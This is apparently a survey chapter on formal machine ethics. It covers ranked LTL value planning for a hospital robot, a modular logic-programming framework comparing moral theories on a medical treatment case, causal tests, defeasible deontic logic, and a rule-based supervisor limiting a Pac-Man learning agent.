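At level 3 the order is safety, courtesy, goals. The plans tie on safety, courtesy decides, and the robot asks.

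At level 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals rank above courtesy. The plans tie on safety again. Asking achieves one goal, but sounding the horn achieves both because the robot also arrives without delay, so the robot chooses the horn.

Near the operating theatre, sounding the horn violates the safety value. The choice is now settled at the first tier, on safety, so the robot asks instead at both level 2 and level 3. At level 1 it would sound the horn even there, because its goals would come before safety. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3.

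If a designer put all four formulas in a single tier, neither plan would rank above the other away from the theatre, because each satisfies three formulas and breaks one that the other satisfies.

In the workshop version, Grandi and colleagues call the morality level possibly the most significant feature of their model. It is based on the idea that values and desires compete, and that an agent is more moral the more readily it gives up its desires for its values. This fits a person tempted to cheat better than it fits the hospital robot. The robot hurries because a patient needs blood, so lowering its morality level makes it do what is presumably right.

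A designer could get the same choices with a fixed order by placing the value "if the delivery is urgent, it arrives without delay" between safety and courtesy. When the delivery is not urgent, both plans satisfy this value trivially, so the robot chooses the more courteous plan and asks. When it is urgent, only sounding the horn satisfies the value, so the robot does that. The robot would have to know whether the delivery is urgent, but whoever sets its morality level has to know that too. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) studies a more general arrangement, in which each context has its own ranking of the objectives.

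### A hard case for strict ranking

Grandi and colleagues think their framework can accommodate any notion of good action but fits pluralistic consequentialism best. On this view, which they associate with the economist Amartya Sen, consequences matter in several ways that may conflict. Ranking values in a strict order is unusual for a pluralist, though. Ross thought the situation determines which duty prevails, whereas in this framework a higher value always takes priority over a lower one.

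*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a 2023 sequel by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, explains this choice. They wanted to guarantee that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, could override an important one, such as safety. Numerical weights don't guarantee this. If safety has a weight of 10 and each courtesy a weight of 1, eleven courtesies justify doing something dangerous.

But the guarantee also holds when the gain in safety is trivial. Suppose the robot is near the operating theatre with blood for a patient who will die without it. The person in its way is wearing headphones, so asking them to move doesn't work. Sounding the horn would work, with a slight risk of startling the surgeon. If that risk is enough for the model to label the horn "dangerous", the robot stays where it is at level 2 or 3, and the patient dies.

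The designer could respond by putting "the patient survives" in the top tier, alongside "never dangerous". Waiting satisfies only "never dangerous", and sounding the horn satisfies only "the patient survives", so the plans are incomparable under the qualitative order. Under the quantitative order they tie, and the next tier decides. At level 2 that tier contains the goals, so the robot sounds the horn. At level 3 it contains courtesy, so the robot waits to avoid annoying someone, and the patient dies. If two patients were waiting for blood, sounding the horn would satisfy two top-tier values and waiting only one, so the robot would sound it at either level. Merging tiers and counting values therefore helps when many people stand to lose, but it still gives a slight risk the same weight as a death.

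A threshold works better in this case. The designer splits danger into grave and slight, then ranks the values in this order: no grave danger, the patient's survival, no slight danger, and courtesy. With this ranking, the robot sounds the horn. The threshold is hard to set, because a risk just above it outweighs everything else, while a risk just below it outweighs only courtesy and the goals.

Small risks can also add up, but a "never" value is either violated or not, however many times the robot breaks it. If the value is never to sound the horn, a plan with fifty blasts violates it no more than a plan with one. Grandi and colleagues point out that an earlier framework by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) does track repeated violations, but only for values that concern single actions.

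A tier can approximate degrees of lateness by including several thresholds, such as "less than five minutes late", "less than ten" and "less than twenty". A delivery three minutes late satisfies all three values, while one fifteen minutes late satisfies only the last, so a robot that counts satisfied values prefers the shorter delay. The blood robot's two goals already work this way, since a late arrival achieves one and a prompt arrival achieves both. But the designer must write a separate formula for each threshold. Strict ranking seems most defensible when the top tier is short and its values cover only grave harms.

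### Why comparing plans is cheap and searching is not

To compare two plans, a program first runs each of them to get its history. It then works out which values hold, starting with the smallest parts of each formula and going backwards from the last state. For example, "p until q" holds at a given moment if q holds then, or if p holds then and "p until q" holds at the next moment. For two twenty-step plans and ten values of ten symbols each, the program fills in about 4,200 true-or-false entries. It then compares the plans tier by tier, starting with the most important values. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the plans and of the formulas, so comparison is well within P.

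Deciding whether a better plan exists requires searching through the possible plans and is PSPACE-complete. Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is also PSPACE-complete.

The proof for conflicts reduces ordinary planning to conflict detection. The robot has a single value, that its goal eventually holds, so it is in a moral conflict exactly when no plan reaches the goal. A fast conflict detector could therefore also quickly determine whether any given planning problem has a solution. The proof for better plans is similar but starts from a plan that misses the goal. A better plan exists exactly when some plan within the allowed number of steps reaches the goal.

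Testing whether a contraction is minimal on the qualitative reading is also PSPACE-complete. A program can first confirm that some plan satisfies all the remaining values, then add back the abandoned values one at a time and check each for a conflict. If adding one back causes no conflict, the robot gave up more than it had to. With three abandoned values, this takes up to four conflict checks, each as hard as planning.

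If the designer limits the robot to short plans, deciding whether a better plan exists is in NP, though finding that plan may still take too long. Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot will often have to use a plan that isn't the best, and they call for methods that at least come close to the best.

### Planning around other agents

In *Moral Planning Agents*, Grandi and colleagues add other agents, all of whom share one ranked list of values. Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, that shares out toys between Adam and Beth. The values, from most to least important, are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody takes a toy from someone else, and that both children end up with the same number of toys. The first and last concern the end of the plan, while the second forbids a kind of action throughout, so the list ranks outcomes and prohibitions together.

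With two toys, Rob gives one to each child. With one toy, the values conflict, and the best he can do is give it to one of the children. If equality is instead ranked above the guarantee of a toy, Rob keeps the toy, because the children are equal when neither has one. Critics of equality as a value have long objected that it can be achieved by making everybody worse off.

All this assumes a central planner that directs everyone. If Rob controls only himself, each of his plans has many possible histories, depending on what the others do. An optimistic agent compares plans by their best outcomes and a pessimistic one by their worst, but either method can fail to separate good plans from bad ones. Whatever Rob plans, Adam could block every move by grabbing the same toy while Beth breaks as many values as she can, so the worst case is equally bad for every plan and a pessimistic Rob has no reason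 to prefer any of them. Optimism fails when several agents could empty a bin, because in the best case somebody else does it, and doing nothing looks as good as emptying it.

Grandi and colleagues suggest that agents should also anticipate blame. An agent is passively blameworthy for a broken value if it could have prevented this by acting differently, given what the others did. It is actively blameworthy if its plan ensured that the value would be broken, whatever the others did. The agent that empties the bin avoids the risk of passive blame that comes with leaving it alone. Rob can avoid blame for theft by never taking a toy, even if Adam takes one.

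These criteria take more computation to apply. Optimistic comparison, pessimistic comparison and both tests for blame are PSPACE-complete. Even with only two plans to consider, the program now has to search through everything the other agents might do.

In *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, Parker (2023) tested several criteria in a simulation. Two agents each chose one of four actions, and a random draw determined which of four weighted values each pair of actions satisfied. Over 100,000 rounds in which both agents had the same weights, two optimists averaged 33.2 points, two pessimists 14.6, and a joint planner choosing for both agents 48.5. Optimists did badly with a partner that acted at random, averaging 9 points, compared with 13.7 for agents that minimised regret. Regret is the gap between what an agent got and the best it could have got given its partner's choice. Parker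 calls the experiment preliminary, and its one-step games with random outcomes differ greatly from the situations a robot would face in a hospital corridor.

In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) define regret as a list rather than a number. It contains the values that an agent satisfied or broke and that would have turned out differently had it acted otherwise. A cleaning robot could then explain that both its options might needlessly leave the bins full, but that one of them at least gets the plants watered. Parker and colleagues also replace fixed plans with strategies, which can respond to what other agents do, and allow for excuses. Suppose the robot has two strategies, and which one works depends on what a customer does. If its choice turns out badly, the robot has an excuse if that strategy would have done better had the customer acted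 differently. They prove that a strategy minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

### Actions with more than one possible result

The original framework assumes that a single robot acts in a known world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action is instantaneous and has one fixed result. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini relax one of these assumptions by letting the agent be unsure of the starting state.

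Actions with several possible results are harder to accommodate. If the hinges squeak only some of the time, the night robot's plan has several possible histories, and "she is never awake" is true in some and false in others. The robot may then need a strategy that depends on what happens. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) draws on best-effort strategies. Such a strategy guarantees the goal whenever a guarantee is possible. If none is possible at first but later events make one possible, the strategy guarantees the goal from then on. A best-effort strategy always exists, but finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal, n, so the worst-case computation time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is about four billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

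Programs can still be useful despite these worst cases. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) look for strategies that achieve as many objectives as possible when no strategy can guarantee them all. One version commits in advance to a largest possible set of objectives it can guarantee, much as a minimal contraction does in a predictable world. Another maximises the objectives actually achieved, which may differ from run to run. A refinement of this second version adopts stronger guarantees as they become available. Their programs solved a large fraction of the benchmark problems within the time limit. In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) give algorithms for determining who is responsible for an outcome, either before or after it occurs.

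This follow-up work consists of theorems, algorithms and simulations. In 2022 Grandi and colleagues said their most important next step was trials on simple robots, and in 2023 Parker described his version of the model as purely theoretical.

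## Separate modules for the facts, the good and the right

In Grandi and colleagues' framework, one ranked list of values determines both what matters and how the robot chooses. People can agree about one of these and disagree about the other. For example, two doctors may both think that saving lives is good, while only one would let a patient die so that his organs could save others. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) handles the two questions in separate modules. It uses the philosophers' terms "the Good" for what is worth bringing about and "the Right" for what an agent may do. Two further modules describe the facts and contain no ethics.

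### From events to verdicts

| Model | What it works out | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What happens after the agent acts | A record of events and facts at each moment |
| Causation | Which events follow from which | A record of causes and consequences |
| The Good | Which events are good or bad, and by how much | A number for each event |
| The Right | Which actions a moral theory permits | A verdict on each action under each theory |

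The agent simulates each available action. The causal model takes the record of events from each simulation and produces a record of causes, which goes to the model of the Right. Theories that judge actions by their consequences also need the numbers from the model of the Good, but a flat ban on killing does not.

The action model uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects that Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world with facts that events can make true or false, much like the night robot's planning problem. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which happen by themselves. In plain English, two of the rules are:

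- A fact is true now if it was true a moment ago and no event has just made it false.
- An automatic event happens whenever all its preconditions are true.

Because of the first rule, designers don't have to list everything that an event leaves unchanged. For example, when the night robot picks up the pills, the door stays closed without a separate rule saying so.

All four modules are written in answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that fit a list of rules. In this language, "not" means that the program can't derive something. The rule about unchanged facts uses this kind of "not", and so does the rule for permissions, which says that an action is permissible under a theory if the program can't derive that it is impermissible.

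This default is convenient, but it means that a missing or misspelt prohibition becomes a permission. For example, the paper's rule for double effect looks up a test called "benefitsCosts", but the test is named "benCosts", so that part of double effect, as written, never forbids anything. The published verdicts match what the intended rule would give.

### Three experimental treatments

In the test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a serious disease. The table shows how each would affect 100 patients.

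| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients whom Gamma cures also need a transplant, and the organs come from the 30 patients it kills.

In the first version of the model of the Good, the only value is helpfulness. Curing people is helpful, killing them is the opposite, and leaving them as they were is neither. An event's weight is the number of people it affects, multiplied by a weight for that group and a weight for the value. The doctor counts all patients equally and has only one value, so both weights are 1, and the last column shows each treatment's total.

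The model of the Right contains eight theories, five of them consequentialist.

| Theory | What it forbids | Treatments it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | An action with bad consequences and no good ones | All three |
| Least bad consequence | An action whose worst consequence is worse than another action's worst | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | An action with a negative total | Beta, Gamma |
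| Act utilitarianism | An action with a lower total than another | Gamma |
| Rule utilitarianism | An action that falls under a rule whose instances have a negative total | All three |
| Code of conduct | An action that causes a killing | None |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | An action that affects people in a way that isn't its aim | None |
| Double effect | An action that is bad in itself, achieves something good by means of something bad, or has a negative total | Beta |

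Act utilitarianism and double effect disagree about Gamma, and the record of causes shows why. Gamma kills patients, their deaths make organs available, and the organs cure others, so the deaths count as a means to a good outcome. Beta kills 25 patients, but nothing good comes of their deaths, so they count as side effects.

Some of the verdicts depend heavily on how the designer set up the case. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, because all three treatments fall under the rule "give uncertain cures", whose instances add up to 20. If Alpha had its own rule, its −5 would make it impermissible. The Kantian theory is also stricter than it looks. It counts patients whose condition doesn't change as people affected, so it would forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the last one.

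The Kantian theory and the code of conduct reject every treatment, but the doctor in the model cannot choose to give none. The framework evaluates actions, and another part of the agent must decide what to do next.

### Changing the account of the Good

Berreby and colleagues then replace helpfulness with the right to life and leave everything else as it was. An event that affects people is now bad if it violates the right and good if it doesn't. Patients whose condition doesn't change are still alive, so they now count as good, and by as much as patients who recover. The new totals are:

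- Alpha: 15 + 65 − 20 = 60
- Beta: 30 + 45 − 25 = 50
- Gamma: 50 + 20 − 30 = 40

Each total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so cures no longer affect it. Act utilitarianism now picks Alpha, which cures the fewest patients and kills more than it cures. The verdicts of three of the eight theories change.

| Theory | Permits, if the Good is helpfulness | Permits, if the Good is the right to life |
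|---|---|---|
| Benefits versus costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

This is the paper's best evidence for separate modules. The change took a few lines of code and left the treatments, the causal rules and the eight theories as they were, so every new verdict must come from the new account of the Good. In a program that mixed these parts together, it would be much harder to find out why the doctor had switched from Gamma to Alpha.

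The example also shows how much can depend on one debatable choice, in this case counting it as good to leave someone's right intact. If the doctor could leave all 100 patients untreated and the program counted them in the same way, that option would score 100, more than any of the three treatments.

A longer French version of the paper, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (2018), drops this rule. An event counts as good only if it prevents something bad or restores something that a right protects, as a cure restores health. If the right to life were the only right, the three treatments would score −20, −25 and −30. Alpha would still be the choice under act utilitarianism, but all three would fail the test of benefits versus costs. Adding a right to health with the same weight would make cures count again and bring back the original totals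 and the choice of Gamma.

The French version also gives the doctor a second value, respect for the dead, which every transplant violates. If this value has the same weight as helpfulness, Gamma's total falls from 20 to −10 and Beta ranks first. So each of the three treatments ranks first under some list of values or rights that a reasonable person might write.

The way events are described can affect a verdict, even though the description is supposed to be free of ethics. In the 2017 version, all the deaths from a treatment form a single event, so the principle of least bad consequence permits only Alpha, with its 20 deaths. In the French version, Berreby and colleagues divide the patients into twenty groups of five and count each group's death as a separate event. The worst consequence of every treatment is then the death of five people, so the same principle permits all three treatments.

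### Working out a verdict or writing it in

The framework grew out of a criticism of programs that have moral conclusions written into them. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) discusses a trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya. Its programmers wrote one rule that labels the death on the sidetrack unintentional and another that labels the death at the footbridge intentional. A moral rule then forbids intentional killing. The verdicts match most people's intuitions, but only because the programmers made the moral distinction themselves, and they would have to make it again for every new variant of the problem.

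Berreby and colleagues want the program to work out such distinctions from general rules. For the trolley problem, those rules have to cover prevention, because saving the five people means preventing the trolley from hitting them. Under their definition, one event prevents another if it removes one of the other event's preconditions, the remaining preconditions would have held at some point, and the other event never happens. Pushing the man off the bridge causes the trolley to hit him, and that collision prevents the one with the five. Hitting the man counts as a means because it is part of the chain that leads to the good result.

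This still depends on a modelling choice, as it did for Lindner and colleagues. If the designer had split the collision into an impact and a death, the death would no longer count as a means.

The designer also still supplies other moral information, such as the doctor's aim of curing people, which is a fact in the program. The 2017 version has no separate account of intentions for double effect, and treats using something as a means as equivalent to intending it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's self-driving car that likes killing dogs would therefore pass the double-effect test, since the dog's death isn't a means to anything. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intentions only implicitly.

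### Causes with and without what-ifs

The causal model finds causes by following the rules, without considering what would have happened otherwise. An event causes a fact if the fact is one of the event's listed effects and is true a moment later. A fact causes an automatic event if the fact is one of the event's preconditions and the event happens. Chains of these links connect an action to its more distant consequences.

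Berreby and colleagues (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, call causation of this kind "blind" because it ignores everything outside the causal chain. Suppose a driver hits a man crossing a motorway, and the next car would certainly have hit him otherwise. The rules record only that the driver hit him. Berreby and colleagues therefore add counterfactual tests of whether the outcome would have happened without the action, whether anything else could have caused it, and whether it was avoidable at all.

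They also test whether the action made the outcome unavoidable. A cook who lights an oven and leaves makes a fire unavoidable if nobody else can get into the kitchen, but not if the next baker is due to turn the oven off. The results of these tests can raise or lower the agent's responsibility, but the agent still counts as a cause.

Counterfactual tests can't simply replace the causal rules, because a harm sometimes has two causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a village that gets its drinking water from a river. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicine. The plant that normally cleans the medicine factory's wastewater has broken down, so either factory alone could now pollute the river badly enough to leave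 the village without drinking water.

If both factories start production at once, HERA's but-for test counts neither as a cause of the village losing its water, because the village would have lost it even if one factory had stayed idle. The do-no-harm checker tries leaving out every combination of actions, but only within one robot's plan, so it wouldn't help if a different robot ran each factory.

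Sarmiento and colleagues use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough to produce the result. Production at the loudspeaker factory is enough on its own, and production at the medicine factory is enough together with the broken cleaning plant. Both sets of conditions held, so production at each factory is a cause.

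If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, its waste cuts off the water first, and only that factory counts as a cause under the NESS test. Under the but-for test, neither factory would count, as before. The NESS test would also count throwing the heaviest person into the sea as a cause of his death in HERA's overloaded boat example, because it is a necessary part of what actually drowns him.

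Sarmiento and colleagues separate causation from blame. When both factories cause the harm, it may still matter that one makes a luxury and the other saves lives, but the ethical modules handle that difference.

Their definition also avoids a flaw in the earlier rules. If a robot presses the "on" button of a lamp that is already on, the earlier rules count the robot as a cause of the light, because "the lamp is on" is a listed effect and is true afterwards. Sarmiento and colleagues count only effects that weren't already true. They also prove that their answer set program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition.

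### Joining a checker to a planner

The 2017 framework evaluates only one action per simulation, and Berreby and colleagues leave plans with several actions to future work. Their 2018 work on causation generates such plans and also records omissions, which are actions the agent could have performed but didn't. A successor, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), assesses whole plans and allows several events to happen at once.

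Another option is to leave the planning to an ordinary planner and send its plans to external checkers. Bourgne and Ganascia did this with Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025). In their example, which involves no robot, an agent has to move personal data between seven servers, some of them outside the European Union, process it and deliver the result.

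The planner produces plans in order of increasing cost. A legal checker rejects any plan that contains an illegal action, such as taking data out of the EU without its owner's permission. An ethical checker then ranks the remaining plans by technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory protection and how little data they use, in that order of importance. It returns the highest-ranked plan and never rejects them all.

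The agent can also change its plan along the way. In one scenario, a server on the chosen route becomes unsafe, and the ethical checker switches to a route that avoids it. In another, the agent has already loaded a data item when the item's owner withdraws permission to take it out of the EU. The legal checker then rejects the old plan, and the agent uses a different set of data.

In the simplest design, the checkers query the planner for every fact they need, which took 16,916 exchanges in the basic scenario. Hayashi and colleagues reduced the number to 25 by giving each checker its own copy of the relevant facts and skipping the checks after any step that left those facts unchanged. Over eight scenarios, these changes also cut the average computing time by about half, though the slowest still took about 50 seconds on a laptop.

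In these trials the planner generated at most 16 plans and selected them by cost alone. If the safest route has a higher cost than all 16, the ethical checker never receives it. Hayashi and colleagues suggest selecting plans by other criteria as well, or consulting the checkers while the planner is still building a plan.

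## Rules with exceptions: defeasible logic

The code of conduct in Berreby and colleagues' medical example has no exceptions, but most everyday moral rules do. "You ought to get vaccinated" doesn't apply to someone whose health makes the vaccine dangerous, and "let the resident sleep" doesn't apply when her painkillers are due. People rarely state these exceptions, and nobody could list them all in advance.

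In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when someone adds another statement, so learning of a health problem can't cancel a duty to get vaccinated. The designer has to write each exception into the rule and revise the rule whenever a new one turns up. In 2012 the philosopher John Horty proposed treating a simple ought as a default, which holds unless something defeats it. Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, implemented this idea in a program and tested it on two cases.

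### Three kinds of rule and a test

Defeasible logic starts from facts, which nothing can override. Maher (2001), in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates the logic's three kinds of rule with examples about animals.

| Kind of rule | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Emus are birds | If its conditions are facts, so is its conclusion |
| Defeasible rule | Birds fly | Supports a conclusion unless contrary evidence defeats it |
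| Defeater | A heavy animal might not be able to fly | Blocks a conclusion but never supports one |

The designer also supplies a superiority relation, which gives some rules priority over others with opposite conclusions. If "a bird with a broken wing doesn't fly" has priority over "birds fly", it follows that a bird with a broken wing doesn't fly. If neither rule has priority, no conclusion follows about whether the bird flies.

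To find out whether a conclusion holds by default, a program goes through these steps:

1. Accept the conclusion if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone.
2. Otherwise, look for a strict or defeasible rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. If there is none, reject the conclusion.
3. Reject the conclusion if its opposite is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone.
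4. Go through every rule for the opposite, including defeaters. Accept the conclusion only if each of these rules has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger rule whose conditions hold and which supports the conclusion.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo extend the test to duties. A rule counts against a duty to do something if it supports either having no such duty or having a duty not to do it. They intend this to stop the program from concluding that someone ought both to do something and not to do it, but they leave the proof for later.

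Suppose the night robot has two defeasible rules and a defeater:

- **Sleep rule:** if the resident is asleep, the robot ought to let her sleep.
- **Dose rule:** if a dose is due, the robot ought to wake her. This rule beats the sleep rule.
- **Recent-pill defeater:** if she took a painkiller in the past hour, perhaps the robot ought to let her sleep.

If a dose is due and she hasn't taken a pill recently, the robot ought to wake her, because the dose rule overrides the weaker sleep rule and the defeater doesn't apply. If she did take a pill recently, the defeater blocks the duty to wake her, because no stronger rule overrides it. But the robot has no duty to let her sleep either. The dose rule still counts against that duty, the sleep rule is too weak to override the dose rule, and a defeater can't support a conclusion. To restore the duty to let her sleep, the designer would have to turn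 the defeater into a defeasible rule that is stronger than the dose rule.

Several rules can together support a conclusion even if none of them outranks every opposing rule, as long as each opposing rule is outranked by at least one of them. In Maher's example, a platypus lays eggs and has a bill, which are both reasons to think it isn't a mammal. It is also a monotreme, which outranks laying eggs, and it has fur, which outranks having a bill, so the conclusion is that a platypus is a mammal. The number of rules on each side doesn't matter. A rule that outranks each of ten opposing rules defeats all ten, just as one important value outweighs any number of lesser ones in Grandi and colleagues' ranking.

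### Two people under the Covid-19 rules

Dennis and Perea del Olmo's first case is a simplified set of pandemic rules. Each exception in the table beats the rule beside it.

| Rule | Exception |
|---|---|
| Everyone ought to get vaccinated | People with a health reason against the vaccine |
| Everyone ought to wear a face mask | People with a mask exemption |
| Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work | Key workers (a defeater) |
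| Unvaccinated people ought not to go to the pub | None |

Ms L. and Ms C. are both unvaccinated. None of the exceptions applies to Ms L., so she ought to get vaccinated, wear a mask and stay away from work and the pub.

Ms C. is a key worker and has a health reason against the vaccine. The health exception defeats her duty to get vaccinated, and the defeater blocks her duty to stay away from work. There is no mask exemption for her in the facts or rules, so that exception does not apply and she ought to wear a mask. She also ought to stay away from the pub, because that rule has no exceptions.

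The health reason excuses Ms C. from vaccination but doesn't allow her into the pub, because an exception cancels only the rule it opposes. A government that found this unfair could add an exception without changing the existing rules. Dennis and Perea del Olmo consider this a major advantage when guidance changes quickly. They also argue that keeping exceptions separate makes rules easier for people to understand, but they didn't test this.

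### A patient who refuses treatment

The second case comes from medical ethics. Mrs A., who is 88, has severe anaemia, possibly from a bleeding stomach, and could die without treatment. Doctors need to examine her before they can treat her, but she refuses both. They would normally have to accept her refusal, but anaemia can affect a person's ability to make decisions.

The main rules, in plain English, are:

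- If the patient may die, the doctor ought to treat her, and a doctor who ought to treat her ought to examine her.
- A doctor who ought to examine or treat a patient ought to obtain her consent.
- An anaemic patient is not in her right mind, unless she has a living will, a document that records her wishes in advance.
- If she is not in her right mind, her refusal doesn't count, and the doctor ought to consult her next of kin.
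- A refusal blocks the duty to do what the patient refused. This rule is a defeater.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo ran three variations.

| What the program knows | What it concludes the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Mrs A. is anaemic | Obtain consent, examine her, treat her, consult her next of kin |
| She is anaemic and refuses treatment | The same four things |
| She is anaemic, refuses treatment and has a living will | Nothing |

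The refusal alone makes no difference because of the doubts about her capacity. The living will removes those doubts, so the refusal counts and the duties no longer apply.

But the second result doesn't follow from the rules as printed, because they include her refusal as a fact, and no rule can override a fact. So the defeater should block the duty to treat her, leaving only the duty to consult her next of kin. A designer could get the reported result by entering "she said no" as the fact and adding a defeasible rule that someone who says no has refused. The rule about patients who aren't in their right mind could then defeat that conclusion.

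In the third variation, the program derives neither a duty to treat Mrs A. nor a duty not to treat her. A robot that may do whatever its rules don't forbid could therefore treat her against her living will. Writing the last rule as a defeasible rule with the same priority would prohibit the treatment.

### Duties without an order

The first variation also reveals a problem for planning. The program lists four duties but doesn't specify that the doctor must obtain consent before examining Mrs A., or that the duty to examine her depends on her answer. A robot following the program could carry out all four in the wrong order.

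Dennis and Perea del Olmo considered making consent a condition of the duty to examine a patient. They would then have needed a separate rule requiring the doctor to ask for consent. They thought this would also misrepresent the medical reasoning, in which the doctor has to ask because the patient needs an examination.

A planner can easily put consent before the examination if the designer makes consent a precondition. In Grandi and colleagues' temporal logic, the value could be "either the patient is never examined, or (not examined) U consent", where U means "until". Neither approach explains why the doctor should ask for consent, whereas the defeasible rule does.

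Another option is to add times to the rules. "A doctor who ought to examine a patient ought to obtain her consent" might become "a doctor who ought to examine a patient at time t ought to ask for her consent at some earlier time s". A second rule would cancel the duty to examine her if she hadn't agreed by time t. Dennis and Perea del Olmo worry that people affected by the rules would find these versions harder to follow, and they doubt that anyone can define when a rule becomes too complicated.

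The program also can't infer that you ought to do something because it leads to something else you ought to do. When Dennis and Perea del Olmo told it that a government ought to enable international travel and that vaccine passports would make this possible, it couldn't infer that the government ought to introduce vaccine passports. They suggest that the logic should at least allow the inference from "X leads to Y" and "you ought to do Y" to "you ought to do X".

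On its own, this inference would produce too many duties. The night robot could warm a cold bedroom by shutting the window, turning up the heating or setting fire to the curtains, and all three would become duties unless stronger rules defeated them. Choosing one acceptable means requires planning. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest combining their logic with a logic of action or with the kind of plan checking that Lindner and colleagues developed.

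### Why the reasoning is fast

Maher proved that a program can find every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory, meaning one without variables, in time that grows linearly with the size of the theory.

His method first rewrites the theory without defeaters or a superiority relation, which makes it longer only by a constant factor. It then simplifies the theory step by step, deleting proved statements from the conditions of other rules and deleting rules that depend on statements it has shown can't be proved. With suitable bookkeeping, it handles each occurrence of a statement only a limited number of times.

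When two rules conflict and neither is stronger, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, so it doesn't need to search through alternatives. In default logic, an older formalism, a reasoner may apply either rule, so thirty separate conflicts can produce over a billion combinations. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them. Cautious reasoning is co-NP-hard both in default logic and in the kind of logic program that Berreby and colleagues use.

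This speed comes with two limitations. Maher's logic allows only rules, whereas default logic also accepts complex statements with "or". Maher's logic also can't detect circular reasoning. Suppose one rule says that a patient is confused if she is unreliable, another says that she is unreliable if she is confused, and there is no other information about either. The program can neither prove nor rule out that she is confused. If confusion would cancel some duty, the program can't derive that duty, even though there is no evidence that she is confused.

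Variables can also make a theory much larger. The program has to replace a rule about any two times with a separate copy for each pair. With twenty time steps, the rule about asking for consent before an examination becomes 190 rules for each patient. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) shows that inference in a related logic takes linear time without variables but exponential time for arbitrary theories.

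The linear time bound also covers only working out the duties in one situation. A planner would have to repeat the test for each possible action to find which duties would apply afterwards.

### Supervising an agent that learns

Defeasible deontic logic has separate rules for facts and for obligations. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) shows why defeaters are useful for explicit permissions. Suppose a rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign allows them. If the designer writes the exception as an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. A defeater lifts the ban without creating a new duty. The paper also extends the logic to cover such permissions while keeping its linear complexity.

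In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used this logic to supervise a program that had learned to play the video game Pac-Man by trial and error. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. After it eats a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for extra points. The supervisor enforced a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts.

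Before each move, the supervisor turns the positions in the maze into facts. Further rules connect the ban to the available moves. For example, a move north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the remaining move it expects to score best. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor rates each one by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it breaks, and the agent chooses among the moves with the highest rating.

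In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld and colleagues ran batches of 1,000 games. For an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, supervision reduced the average number eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043, while the win rate fell only from 90.9% to 90.7%. The supervisor rarely had to process more than 50 rules and took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions.

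Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent them with a rule against entering cells containing power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. With this rule, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. It didn't need the power pellets to win, but its learned strategy kept directing it towards them. When the supervisor ruled out moving onto a power pellet, the next-best action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay in place until a ghost caught it.

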